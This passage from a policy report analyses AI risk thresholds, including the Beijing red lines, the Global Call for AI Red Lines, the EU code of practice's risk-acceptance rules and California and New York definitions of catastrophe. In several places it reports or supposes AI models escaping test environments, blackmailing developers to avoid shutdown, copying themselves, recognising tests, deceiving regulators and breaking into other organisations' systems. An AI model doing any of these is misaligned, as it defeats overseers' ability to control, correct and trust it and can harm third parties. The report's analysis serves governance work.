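A score above 60 per cent is therefore better evidence about the quality of a test than about the danger of a model. A developer can lower the score by making its tests more realistic, without changing the model, and that is a real improvement. Li and colleagues want developers to report how recognisable each test is alongside its results. A good result should count for less if the model could easily recognise the test, and a regulator could reasonably require other evidence before release. Halting development at 60 per cent seems too strong a response to a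 figure that varies so much with the test and the question.

### "Good, not perfect"

Raman and colleagues anticipate many of these problems. They argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, because data are scarce and the harms may be irreversible. Six months later, Schuett and colleagues still considered it unclear which thresholds would be appropriate, so anyone who had waited for agreement would have had no thresholds to use.

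The defence works well against the complaint that the figures are somewhat arbitrary, because a 25-point gain is a definite figure that another laboratory can check and a critic can call too high. It gives less support to the claim that the threshold is cautious. The researchers could not know that 25 points erred on the side of safety without some idea of how many people would attempt an attack and how many each attack would kill. With ten attempts a year, a model below their threshold could still contribute to a disaster every year.

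The Berkeley researchers want regulators, rather than companies, to set the limits on risk, with advice from many groups. Developers would have to prove that their models stay within those limits. Most of the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues also favor this approach. The Berkeley researchers point out that tolerance for risk differs between countries, and that damage a rich country could repair might be catastrophic in a poor one.

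Four months later, the same researchers argued in the Tech Policy Press article *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) that the matter had become urgent. They pointed out that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early-warning level for cyberattacks. Google had said a later version might reach the full threshold within months. Google alone had set the threshold and judged whether the model had crossed it, and it would also decide what to do next. The researchers wanted independent bodies to help set thresholds and warn when models came close, and they wanted every response plan to include the option of refusing a release.

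## Campaigns for international red lines

Some campaigners want governments to ban certain uses and behaviours of AI outright, and call these bans red lines. A group of scientists proposed five of them in Beijing in March 2024. In September 2025, a much larger campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026.

### The Beijing statement

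The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit. Twenty-four experts signed the resulting statement, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs.

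The table gives the five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The signatories considered the list incomplete and planned to add to it.

| Red line | No AI system should... | What the signatories left undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | How large an improvement counts |
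| Power seeking | "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" | "Unduly" |
| Assisting weapon development | "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons | "Substantially" |
| Cyberattacks | be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | "Serious" |
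| Deception | be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" its likelihood or capability of crossing the other lines | "Consistently" |

A system could cross the red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception just by being capable of them, even if it never did any harm. The line on power seeking concerns actions, so a system able to seize power would not cross it until it tried to do so.

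The signatories also wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. These thresholds would help governments decide which models to watch, while red lines would determine which ones nobody may build or use. A country's developers would have access to global markets only if an international audit found that the country's regulations met common standards.

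On the second day, the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the research group FAR.AI. The officials did not commit their government to anything.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society run the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which they launched on 22 September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. The campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) stated its aim of "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026.

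More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, according to the campaign's website. They include former presidents Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Mary Robinson of Ireland, as well as 15 winners of Nobel prizes or the Turing Award. Some signatories work for leading developers, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, signed as a company, but by December 2025 it had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

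The short text they signed calls for an agreement that is "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", and that makes all advanced developers accountable to shared thresholds. It does not list any red lines, which the organisers define as prohibitions on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". The organisers want scientists and diplomats to choose the lines, and they offer examples without endorsing them.

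Some of the examples would prohibit certain uses of AI, such as deciding to launch nuclear weapons, killing people without meaningful human control, or posing as a human without disclosure. The others would rule out systems that can help people develop weapons of mass destruction, that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without authorisation, or that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them.

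The organisers want a treaty with a clear list of prohibitions, ways to verify compliance, and an independent body to oversee it. National governments would license advanced systems and punish violations. An international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, could check compliance in every country.

### The end-of-2026 aim

The signatories asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, a deadline the campaign is almost certain to miss. On the campaign's website, the organisers describe a more modest goal for that date, either a General Assembly resolution that invites negotiations or a ministerial statement that launches them. Either would only begin the work of reaching an agreement.

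The organisers had hoped countries would endorse some initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but the summit's declaration contained none. On 7 September, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, urged the countries involved in AI development to agree on red lines and asked, "where is the action?", according to Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026).

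Two weeks later, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The group included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa, but nobody from the United States or China. They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", which is a much weaker consequence than a ban.

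The American government opposed the idea. Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. The next day, the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

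On 24 September, a year after the launch, the campaign's organisers issued a new statement with another group, AI Safety Connect. They still asked governments to open negotiations, but they put more emphasis on a threshold. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), they complain that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits" on AI that improves itself, and want governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that outsiders verify.

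In November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a declaration in Paris. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) says they promised a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks. But the declaration sets no shared risk limits, and CeSIA said it lacked teeth, as Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

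On 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested that they could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Even if countries meet his deadline, they will finish almost a year after the campaign's deadline, and they will have a framework for managing risk rather than a list of bans. Guterres does want a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, but he is still calling for negotiations to begin, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

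### How a red line differs from a Seoul threshold

A company whose model crosses a Seoul threshold may still release it with good enough safeguards, but a red line in the strict sense applies regardless of safeguards. In the hypothetical pathogen example, access controls and a vaccine stockpile cut the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 25,000 a year, which might justify release under a Seoul threshold. Under a ban on models that substantially help people design biological weapons, the company could not release the model at either level of risk.

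Campaigners do not always distinguish red lines from Seoul thresholds. The Global Call's organisers cite OpenAI's rule for models with critical hacking abilities as a red line already in operation. But the rule allowed OpenAI to release GPT-6 Astra once it had specified safeguards and judged them sufficient, so it worked as a Seoul threshold.

Some of the organisers' own examples also depend on safeguards. One would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, which suggests that a controlled release would be allowed. Whether OpenAI's vetting of Astra's users counts as control is the same kind of question as whether a risk is "adequately mitigated".

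The Beijing wording is similarly ambiguous, because the scientists wrote "system" rather than "model". If the system includes its filters and monitors, a developer can comply by adding safeguards to a dangerous model. If it means the model alone, safeguards don't count, and the rule is much stricter than anything the companies have adopted.

Bans on uses are clearer than bans on abilities. A government can comply with a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons by leaving the decision to people. Complying with a ban on an ability is harder because a developer may not know what a model can do until after training and testing it.

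### What a verifier would measure

Under the Beijing wording of the line against self-replication, no system should be *able* to copy itself, so a verifier would have to test for that ability. The line seems the simplest of the five only if one considers just whether a system has already copied itself.

A model that runs on its developer's servers would have to complete several steps to copy itself. Suppose that testers let a model attempt each one in a secure copy of the real environment, with these invented results:

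- It obtains its own weights in 1 of 2 attempts.
- Once it has them, it gets control of a large enough server in 2 of 5.
- It installs the copy and starts it in 4 of 5.
- The copy keeps running for a month without human help in 1 of 4.

The chance that one attempt succeeds from start to finish is

1/2 × 2/5 × 4/5 × 1/4 = 1/25,

or 4 per cent. The verifier would then have to decide whether a system that succeeds once in 25 attempts is "able" to replicate. If it could make 100 independent attempts, it would have a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. For its own early warning sign in 2023, Anthropic chose 50 per cent success on a list of test tasks.

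The result also depends on security. If the developer's protections let the model obtain the weights in only 1 of 500 attempts, the total falls to 1 in 6,250. If anyone can download the weights, the first step is certain to succeed and the total rises to 8 per cent. The verifier needs a rule about whether to test the model alone or with its developer's protections.

The Beijing red line also covers new systems "of similar or greater abilities", so a model could cross it by training a different model. A verifier would need tests to compare the two models' abilities and a score at which they count as similar.

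Read literally, the Beijing wording requires that a system need both human approval and human assistance to copy itself. A model that could install a copy of itself unaided, but only after an engineer approved, would breach it. The Global Call requires only authorisation. A verifier would have to inspect the company's access controls and internal records, and decide whether an engineer who approves a long plan has explicitly approved every copy made under it.

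Self-improvement is even harder to measure, because developers already use AI to help build new models. A verifier would have to estimate how much of the progress from one model to the next came from AI, and how much humans directed that AI work. Anthropic revised its definition of accelerated progress twice in 2026, and a treaty would need a definition that rival governments could apply in the same way.

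### The case for bans without numbers

Türk told the Human Rights Council that AI is too powerful if it "escapes its testing environment" or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. A ban based on that standard is easy to explain, and nobody has to estimate a probability to apply it. By that standard, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July were already too powerful. But governments would learn of such a breach only after it happened. To prevent one, they would have to judge in advance how likely a model was to escape.

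Rivals may also find it easier to agree on a ban than on a numerical threshold. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord, who attended the Beijing meeting, found "remarkable agreement" on red lines, according to Silicon UK. The Global Call's organisers report that the same six dangers came up independently in each of the workshops they held in several countries. In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

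This evidence is encouraging but limited. Scientists can agree on the wording of a red line without agreeing on how to test a model against it. The presidents' agreement covers a use that neither military had much reason to want, and neither government has to let the other check its command systems. A ban on self-improving AI would require both countries to give up something their companies are competing to build.

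Vague wording is a serious objection to bans, but it applies to other thresholds too. "Substantially" in the Beijing statement is vague in much the same way as "significantly" in Anthropic's policy, and people could accept either word while judging the risk very differently. The vagueness matters more in a ban, because a model just over the line has to stay off the market however useful it is, whereas under a Seoul threshold the developer could add safeguards in proportion to the danger.

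A ban would also give developers a strong reason to test less thoroughly or to interpret "able" in their own favor, because they could lose an expensive model rather than just have to add safeguards. A ban therefore depends on outside inspectors even more than a threshold does.

The organisers cite arms control as proof that inspection can work. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. But they could find and weigh those weapons, whereas a model's abilities show up only in tests, which it may distinguish from ordinary use. The organisers also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme after joining it.

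A smaller group of countries could still adopt red lines first. The organisers cite the 1997 treaty banning landmines, which the largest military powers refused to join. That approach is less promising for frontier AI, because most leading developers are American or Chinese. The Beijing scientists' plan to make market access depend on compliance would give the group some leverage if its members were willing to go without the best models.

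### Whether a ban means zero risk

A ban permits no violations, but it does not specify how unlikely a violation must be before a developer may proceed. If the chance had to be zero, a developer would need something like a mathematical proof that its model could never cross the red line. No developer can provide such a proof for a frontier model, so the ban would cover every frontier model.

The Beijing scientists evidently meant something less absolute. They put the burden on developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines, through "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". These methods give very different degrees of confidence. If a model fails to copy itself in 300 independent tests, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at 95 per cent confidence. To lower that figure to 1 in a million,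 testers would need about 3 million attempts without a success. The scientists did not say how much evidence would be convincing.

A regulator could fill the gap by requiring developers to show that the chance of an unauthorised copy is below, say, 1 in 100,000 a year. The rule would then specify a probability, a period and a consequence, but it would still not be a quantified acceptable-risk level because it would not state the size of the harm. An escaped copy might do nothing or might shut down a power grid.

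Aviation regulators use both absolute bans and probability limits. They forbid any design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe, which engineers can check by examining the design. They cannot rule out combinations of failures, so they apply a one-in-a-billion limit to those. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is like the single-failure rule, because a government can design its command system to require a human decision. A ban on systems able to copy themselves would also need a probability limit, because no one can yet inspect a model and confirm that it lacks this ability.

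## Risk acceptance criteria in the European Union's code of practice

The European Union connected the Seoul idea of intolerable-risk thresholds to the law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 offers one way to do so. Under the code, a developer may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, but the developer also chooses the criteria for acceptability.

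### What the AI Act requires

The Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk". This is a risk, specific to the most capable models, that could significantly affect the EU market through a model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that models above its compute threshold pose such a risk. Article 55 gives their providers, the companies that put them on the market, four duties:

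- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- record and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but Article 55 doesn't specify how much risk may remain after mitigation, so the Code had to.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to lead the nine-month drafting of the code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules on systemic risk in its Safety and Security chapter. One of the experts, Markus Anderljung, had co-written the 2024 paper with Koessler. Like that paper, the chapter relies mainly on capability thresholds, with risk estimates to inform the decision.

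Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. Signatories can point to the Code to show that they comply, although following it is not conclusive proof. Other providers have to show compliance by different means.

### How a provider decides that a risk is acceptable

A provider must complete a full risk assessment at least once before it puts a model on the market. It first identifies the model's systemic risks, which always include four that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It then analyses each risk, partly by testing the model, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

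To make that decision, the provider divides each of the four specified risks into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. Their definitions "may additionally incorporate" the model's propensities (how it tends to behave), risk estimates, or other suitable metrics. For other systemic risks, the provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

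Signatories to the Code must explain how they will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why this ensures that both are acceptable. After adding a safety margin, they will "only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable".

| Step | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Measurable capabilities, with at least one tier not yet reached | Propensities, risk estimates and other metrics |
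| Risk estimate | Probability and severity of harm | Numbers |
| Safety margin | A margin appropriate to the risk | Any particular size |
| Decision | A finding on each risk and on the overall risk | A maximum probability or amount of harm |
| Justification | Detailed reasons, sent to the regulator | Advice from governments on whether to proceed |

The Code is stricter than the Seoul commitments in several ways. In Seoul, companies promised to stop "in the extreme", if no safeguards could keep a risk below their threshold. Under the Code, a provider must determine that the risks are acceptable before it goes ahead. It must also act if it can reasonably foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, and it may have to withdraw a model already on the market.

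The provider must also give the Commission's AI Office its framework and a report on each model, with only the redactions that national security law requires. It has to publish summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

### Whether a provider has to give a probability

For each systemic risk, the Code says a provider must "estimate the probability and severity of harm". Under the Seoul commitments, companies could define their thresholds without estimating risk. The Code allows the estimate to be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", so a provider has to address probability but does not have to give a number. One of the Code's examples is a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical". Another is a matrix entry that combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high".

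Risk ratings expressed in words can hide very large differences in probability. Suppose two providers both rate an AI-assisted epidemic as unlikely but high in impact. If one means a 1 in 50 chance per year and the other means 1 in 50,000, the AI Office will see identical entries for risks whose probabilities differ a thousandfold.

The Code also gives an example of a numerical estimate, which combines a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. The example does not specify a time period, so readers cannot tell whether the percentages are annual.

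The Code requires a provider to consider its risk estimate when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but it does not require the provider to set a maximum. Even a careful numerical estimate may therefore have no limit to be compared with. Of the four elements of a quantified acceptable-risk level, the Code requires only the consequence. A provider's framework could add the other three and still be consistent with the Code, for example by attaching a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year to a capability tier.

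### The safety margin and the overall risk

The safety margin has to allow for the possibility that the model improves after the assessment, that the tests fail to draw out everything it can do, and that people find ways around the safeguards.

Suppose a provider's tier for biological weapons begins at a score of 50 on a test of laboratory planning, and a new model scores 42. If the provider's past tests have understated its models' abilities by up to 10 points, the true score could be 52, so the provider should treat the model as having reached the tier. But the Code requires only an "appropriate" safety margin, so a provider that thought 5 points was enough would put the same model below the tier.

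The requirement to judge the overall risk is hard to meet with capability tiers alone, because a provider cannot add a virology score to a hacking score. Campos and colleagues propose a risk budget that combines probabilities instead. The drafters did not require numbers here either, but it is hard to see how a provider could properly justify its finding without them.

### What happened to "unacceptable"

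According to the legal information service Lexis+, an earlier draft, which the drafters hoped to finalise by 2 May 2025, required providers to separate risks into acceptable and unacceptable tiers. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, promised further changes after feedback. The rules on acceptance in the final text do not use the word "unacceptable".

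Two templates that METR wrote to help companies draft their frameworks reflect the change. The first, based mainly on the third draft, has a section headed "Known unacceptable risks" that covers how a company will detect and mitigate them. METR rewrote the template in August 2025 to follow the final Code, and its summary now has sections on "risk acceptance determination" and on when the company expects to reach higher tiers (METR, 2025).

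The final wording is looser in that a provider needs a tier that its model has not reached, but does not have to call that tier unacceptable. When a model reaches the top tier, the provider can add another above it, describe the extra safeguards it will use, and continue. In a report published a month before the final Code, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that defining an unacceptable level "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept". It suggested basing tiers on the harm a system could be expected to cause.

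The practical loss is probably smaller than the change of wording suggests. Even in the earlier draft, safeguards could make a risk acceptable, so an "unacceptable" tier would not necessarily have kept a model off the market. The final Code still forbids a provider to proceed unless it finds the risks acceptable. However, outsiders lost the chance to challenge a company by citing a level it had itself labelled too dangerous.

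### Whether the tiers bind companies in advance

Supporters of the Code think its main strength is that it makes companies set their criteria early. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that providers choose how much risk to accept, but argues that fixed criteria stop them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* makes the same argument. It also welcomes the duty to estimate risk, since companies usually just compare test results with capability thresholds.

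They are right that this is an improvement, but the criteria are less fixed than they suggest. A provider has to confirm its framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market, by which time it may already have most of the model's test results. It can also update the framework later without the AI Office's approval, as long as it records how and why and gives the office the new version within five business days. The Code does not forbid a provider from raising a tier to fit a new model, though having to record the change may discourage this.

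The Code does address one weakness in OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra, which is that OpenAI published its standard for the model's safeguards only two days before release. Under the Code, a framework must describe, at least in outline, the safeguards that each tier will require, and one tier must lie beyond the model's present abilities. A provider should therefore have some plan for a more dangerous model before it builds one. OpenAI may have told the AI Office more, and earlier, than it told the public.

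The Code exempts a provider from its rules on protecting a model from theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little from the weaker model. But it means that when one company releases a powerful open model, the Code requires less security from others.

### Objections from companies and critics

Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created "legal uncertainties" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). The American government reportedly accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

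The acceptance rule gives some support to Kaplan's complaints that the Code creates uncertainty and goes beyond the Act. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" but not "acceptable", so a provider cannot be sure that the AI Office will agree with its judgement. Article 55 of the Act requires providers to mitigate risks but does not expressly require them to stop if they cannot. The Commission could remove most of the uncertainty by publishing a maximum level of risk, but companies would then have a stronger case that this number went beyond the Act.

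Other critics think the Code leaves too much to companies. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the office enforces rules that depend on definitions it has little power over and cannot easily compare. Companies decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

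She slightly overstates her criticism when she writes that nobody compels providers to disclose such choices as decisions. The Code requires signatories to justify their acceptance criteria and describe how they decided to proceed. But the full explanation goes to the AI Office, so her proposal would still help the public compare companies' standards.

### Who signed

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

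Nine of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments are on the list, counting xAI, but none of the Chinese companies among the twenty are. Two of the nine, IBM and Mistral AI, had published no safety framework by December 2025, although they had promised to in Seoul. The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires a framework only from companies that provide a model with systemic risk.

The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the chapter assuming it would cover only 5 to 15 providers. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to update the threshold or find other ways to focus on the most advanced models. They also wanted the chapter reviewed regularly, perhaps every two years.

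Bertuzzi reported that companies that signed the code could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Those benefits mattered little until August 2026, because the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules had applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own tests on a model and ask a provider to fix problems. The Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

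The staff is small for such strong powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Code's chairs had called for an AI safety unit of 100.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the office had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient.

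On 6 December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. It had therefore announced no finding on whether any provider's acceptance criteria were good enough.

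The investigations may depend on a difference between the Code and the Act. Signatories to the Code promise not to develop, use or sell a model until they have found its risks acceptable, which plainly covers a dangerous test inside a company. But the Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the experts are right, the Commission may struggle to enforce one of the Code's most valuable promises, because it can fine companies for breaking the Act but not for breaking the Code alone.

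### Who decides the acceptable level

The provider defines the risk tiers, chooses the safety margin, estimates the risk and makes the initial decision on whether it is acceptable. The Code does not require the AI Office to approve that decision before a release.

The Commission can disagree after a provider has accepted a risk. It could reject the provider's justification as inadequate, test the model itself, and ask for more safeguards or a withdrawal from the market if it found serious grounds for concern. Under the Seoul commitments, no one could overrule a company. The Commission has not published its own level of acceptable risk, however, so it would have to explain, case by case, why a risk that the provider had accepted was too high. Britain's nuclear inspectors also judge individual cases, but operators know the basic safety level before they apply to build a plant.

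European officials are working on several kinds of guidance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers who inside a company should manage and oversee risk. The AI Office has published a workshop report on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, and has asked experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, is meant to make companies apply the Code consistently. Once a formal European standard is available, providers will be able to rely on it instead of the Code.

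Better tests and more independent evaluators would give the Commission stronger evidence about how dangerous a model is. The Commission would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable before it could judge whether a provider has accepted too much.

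## Definitions of catastrophic harm in American law and the 2026 White House accord

California and New York laws define an AI catastrophe by the number of deaths and injuries and the dollar value of damage, but neither state has set a numerical limit on how likely a catastrophe may be. The three most important bills are California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024; its successor, SB 53, in force since January 2026; and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. The federal government relied instead on a voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September.

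### How the three bills define a catastrophe

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, and some versions adapted from them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said the bill targeted models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

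The bill listed four kinds of "critical harm". The first was the use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties. The second and third were cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and serious crimes that a model commits with little human oversight, if either causes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The fourth was any other grave harm of comparable severity. The bill did not define "mass casualties".

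Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. Exactly a year later he approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which defines "catastrophic risk" with exact figures for the harm.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or certain crimes with no meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualties, weapons, crimes and loss of control as though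 any one of them were enough.

New York changed its definition after the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments with lawmakers. In March 2026 she signed the amended text, which largely follows California's law.

| Bill | Size of harm | Causal link | Likelihood | Main duty |
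|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | Mass casualties or, for cyberattacks and a model's own crimes, $500 million in damage | "Caused or materially enabled" by the model | "Unreasonable risk" | Take reasonable care, and do not release a model that poses such a risk |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | "Materially contribute" | "Foreseeable and material risk" | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents |
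| RAISE Act, June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | "Caused or materially enabled", with extra conditions if a person did the harm | "Unreasonable risk" | Do not deploy a model that creates such a risk |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents |

The extra conditions in New York's first version would have made it hard to hold a developer responsible for a terrorist's attack. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the attack had to be a foreseeable and "probable consequence" of them. It also had to be possible for the developer to prevent or reduce the harm with reasonable measures. Terrorist attacks are rare, so a developer could nearly always argue that one was possible but not probable. The "materially contribute" test is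 easier to meet.

Both California bills exclude harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere, but they define "elsewhere" differently. Under SB 1047, it could include a smaller AI model that the bill did not cover. SB 53 counts only sources other than foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, so a company can't defend itself by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 has a similar effect.

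### One attack under each definition

Suppose a man with some training in chemistry uses a frontier model to make a nerve agent and releases it in a railway station. The model gives him expert-level help he could not have found elsewhere. Twelve people die, 48 are seriously injured, and the clean-up and closures cost $600 million.

| Definition | Does the attack meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Probably | A chemical weapon caused what most people would call mass casualties |
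| SB 53 | Yes, as to the harm | 60 deaths and serious injuries exceed 50 |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | No | 60 is below 100, and $600 million is below $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Yes, as to the harm | Same figures as SB 53 |
| OpenAI's definition of severe harm | No | It requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |

The entries for SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act include the words "as to the harm" because those laws define a risk, not an event. A court would also have to decide whether the risk had been foreseeable and material before the attack. The developer might still have created a catastrophic risk if the wind had carried the gas away from the platform and only 20 people had been hurt, since the same release on another day could have hurt 60.

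The definitions also differ on whether a cyberattack counts when a human is in control. Suppose a criminal follows a model's precise instructions to shut down a regional power grid, causing $2 billion in damage. SB 1047 expressly covered such instructions. Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, so this attack apparently falls outside the definition, even though the damage is twice the threshold. The gap is significant because one of the main things companies test for is whether a model makes human hackers more dangerous.

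### Whether the laws forbid a level of risk

SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. It would also have required them, before training began, to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely.

"Unreasonable" has a long history in American negligence law. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is required if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. Courts treat this formula as a guide rather than a rule, but it shows why "unreasonable risk" doesn't correspond to any fixed probability.

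Suppose that a model creates a 1 in 100 chance each year of a $5 billion disaster, and that vetting its users for $20 million a year would cut the chance to 1 in 1,000. The vetting prevents an expected loss of

(1/100 − 1/1,000) × $5 billion = $45 million a year,

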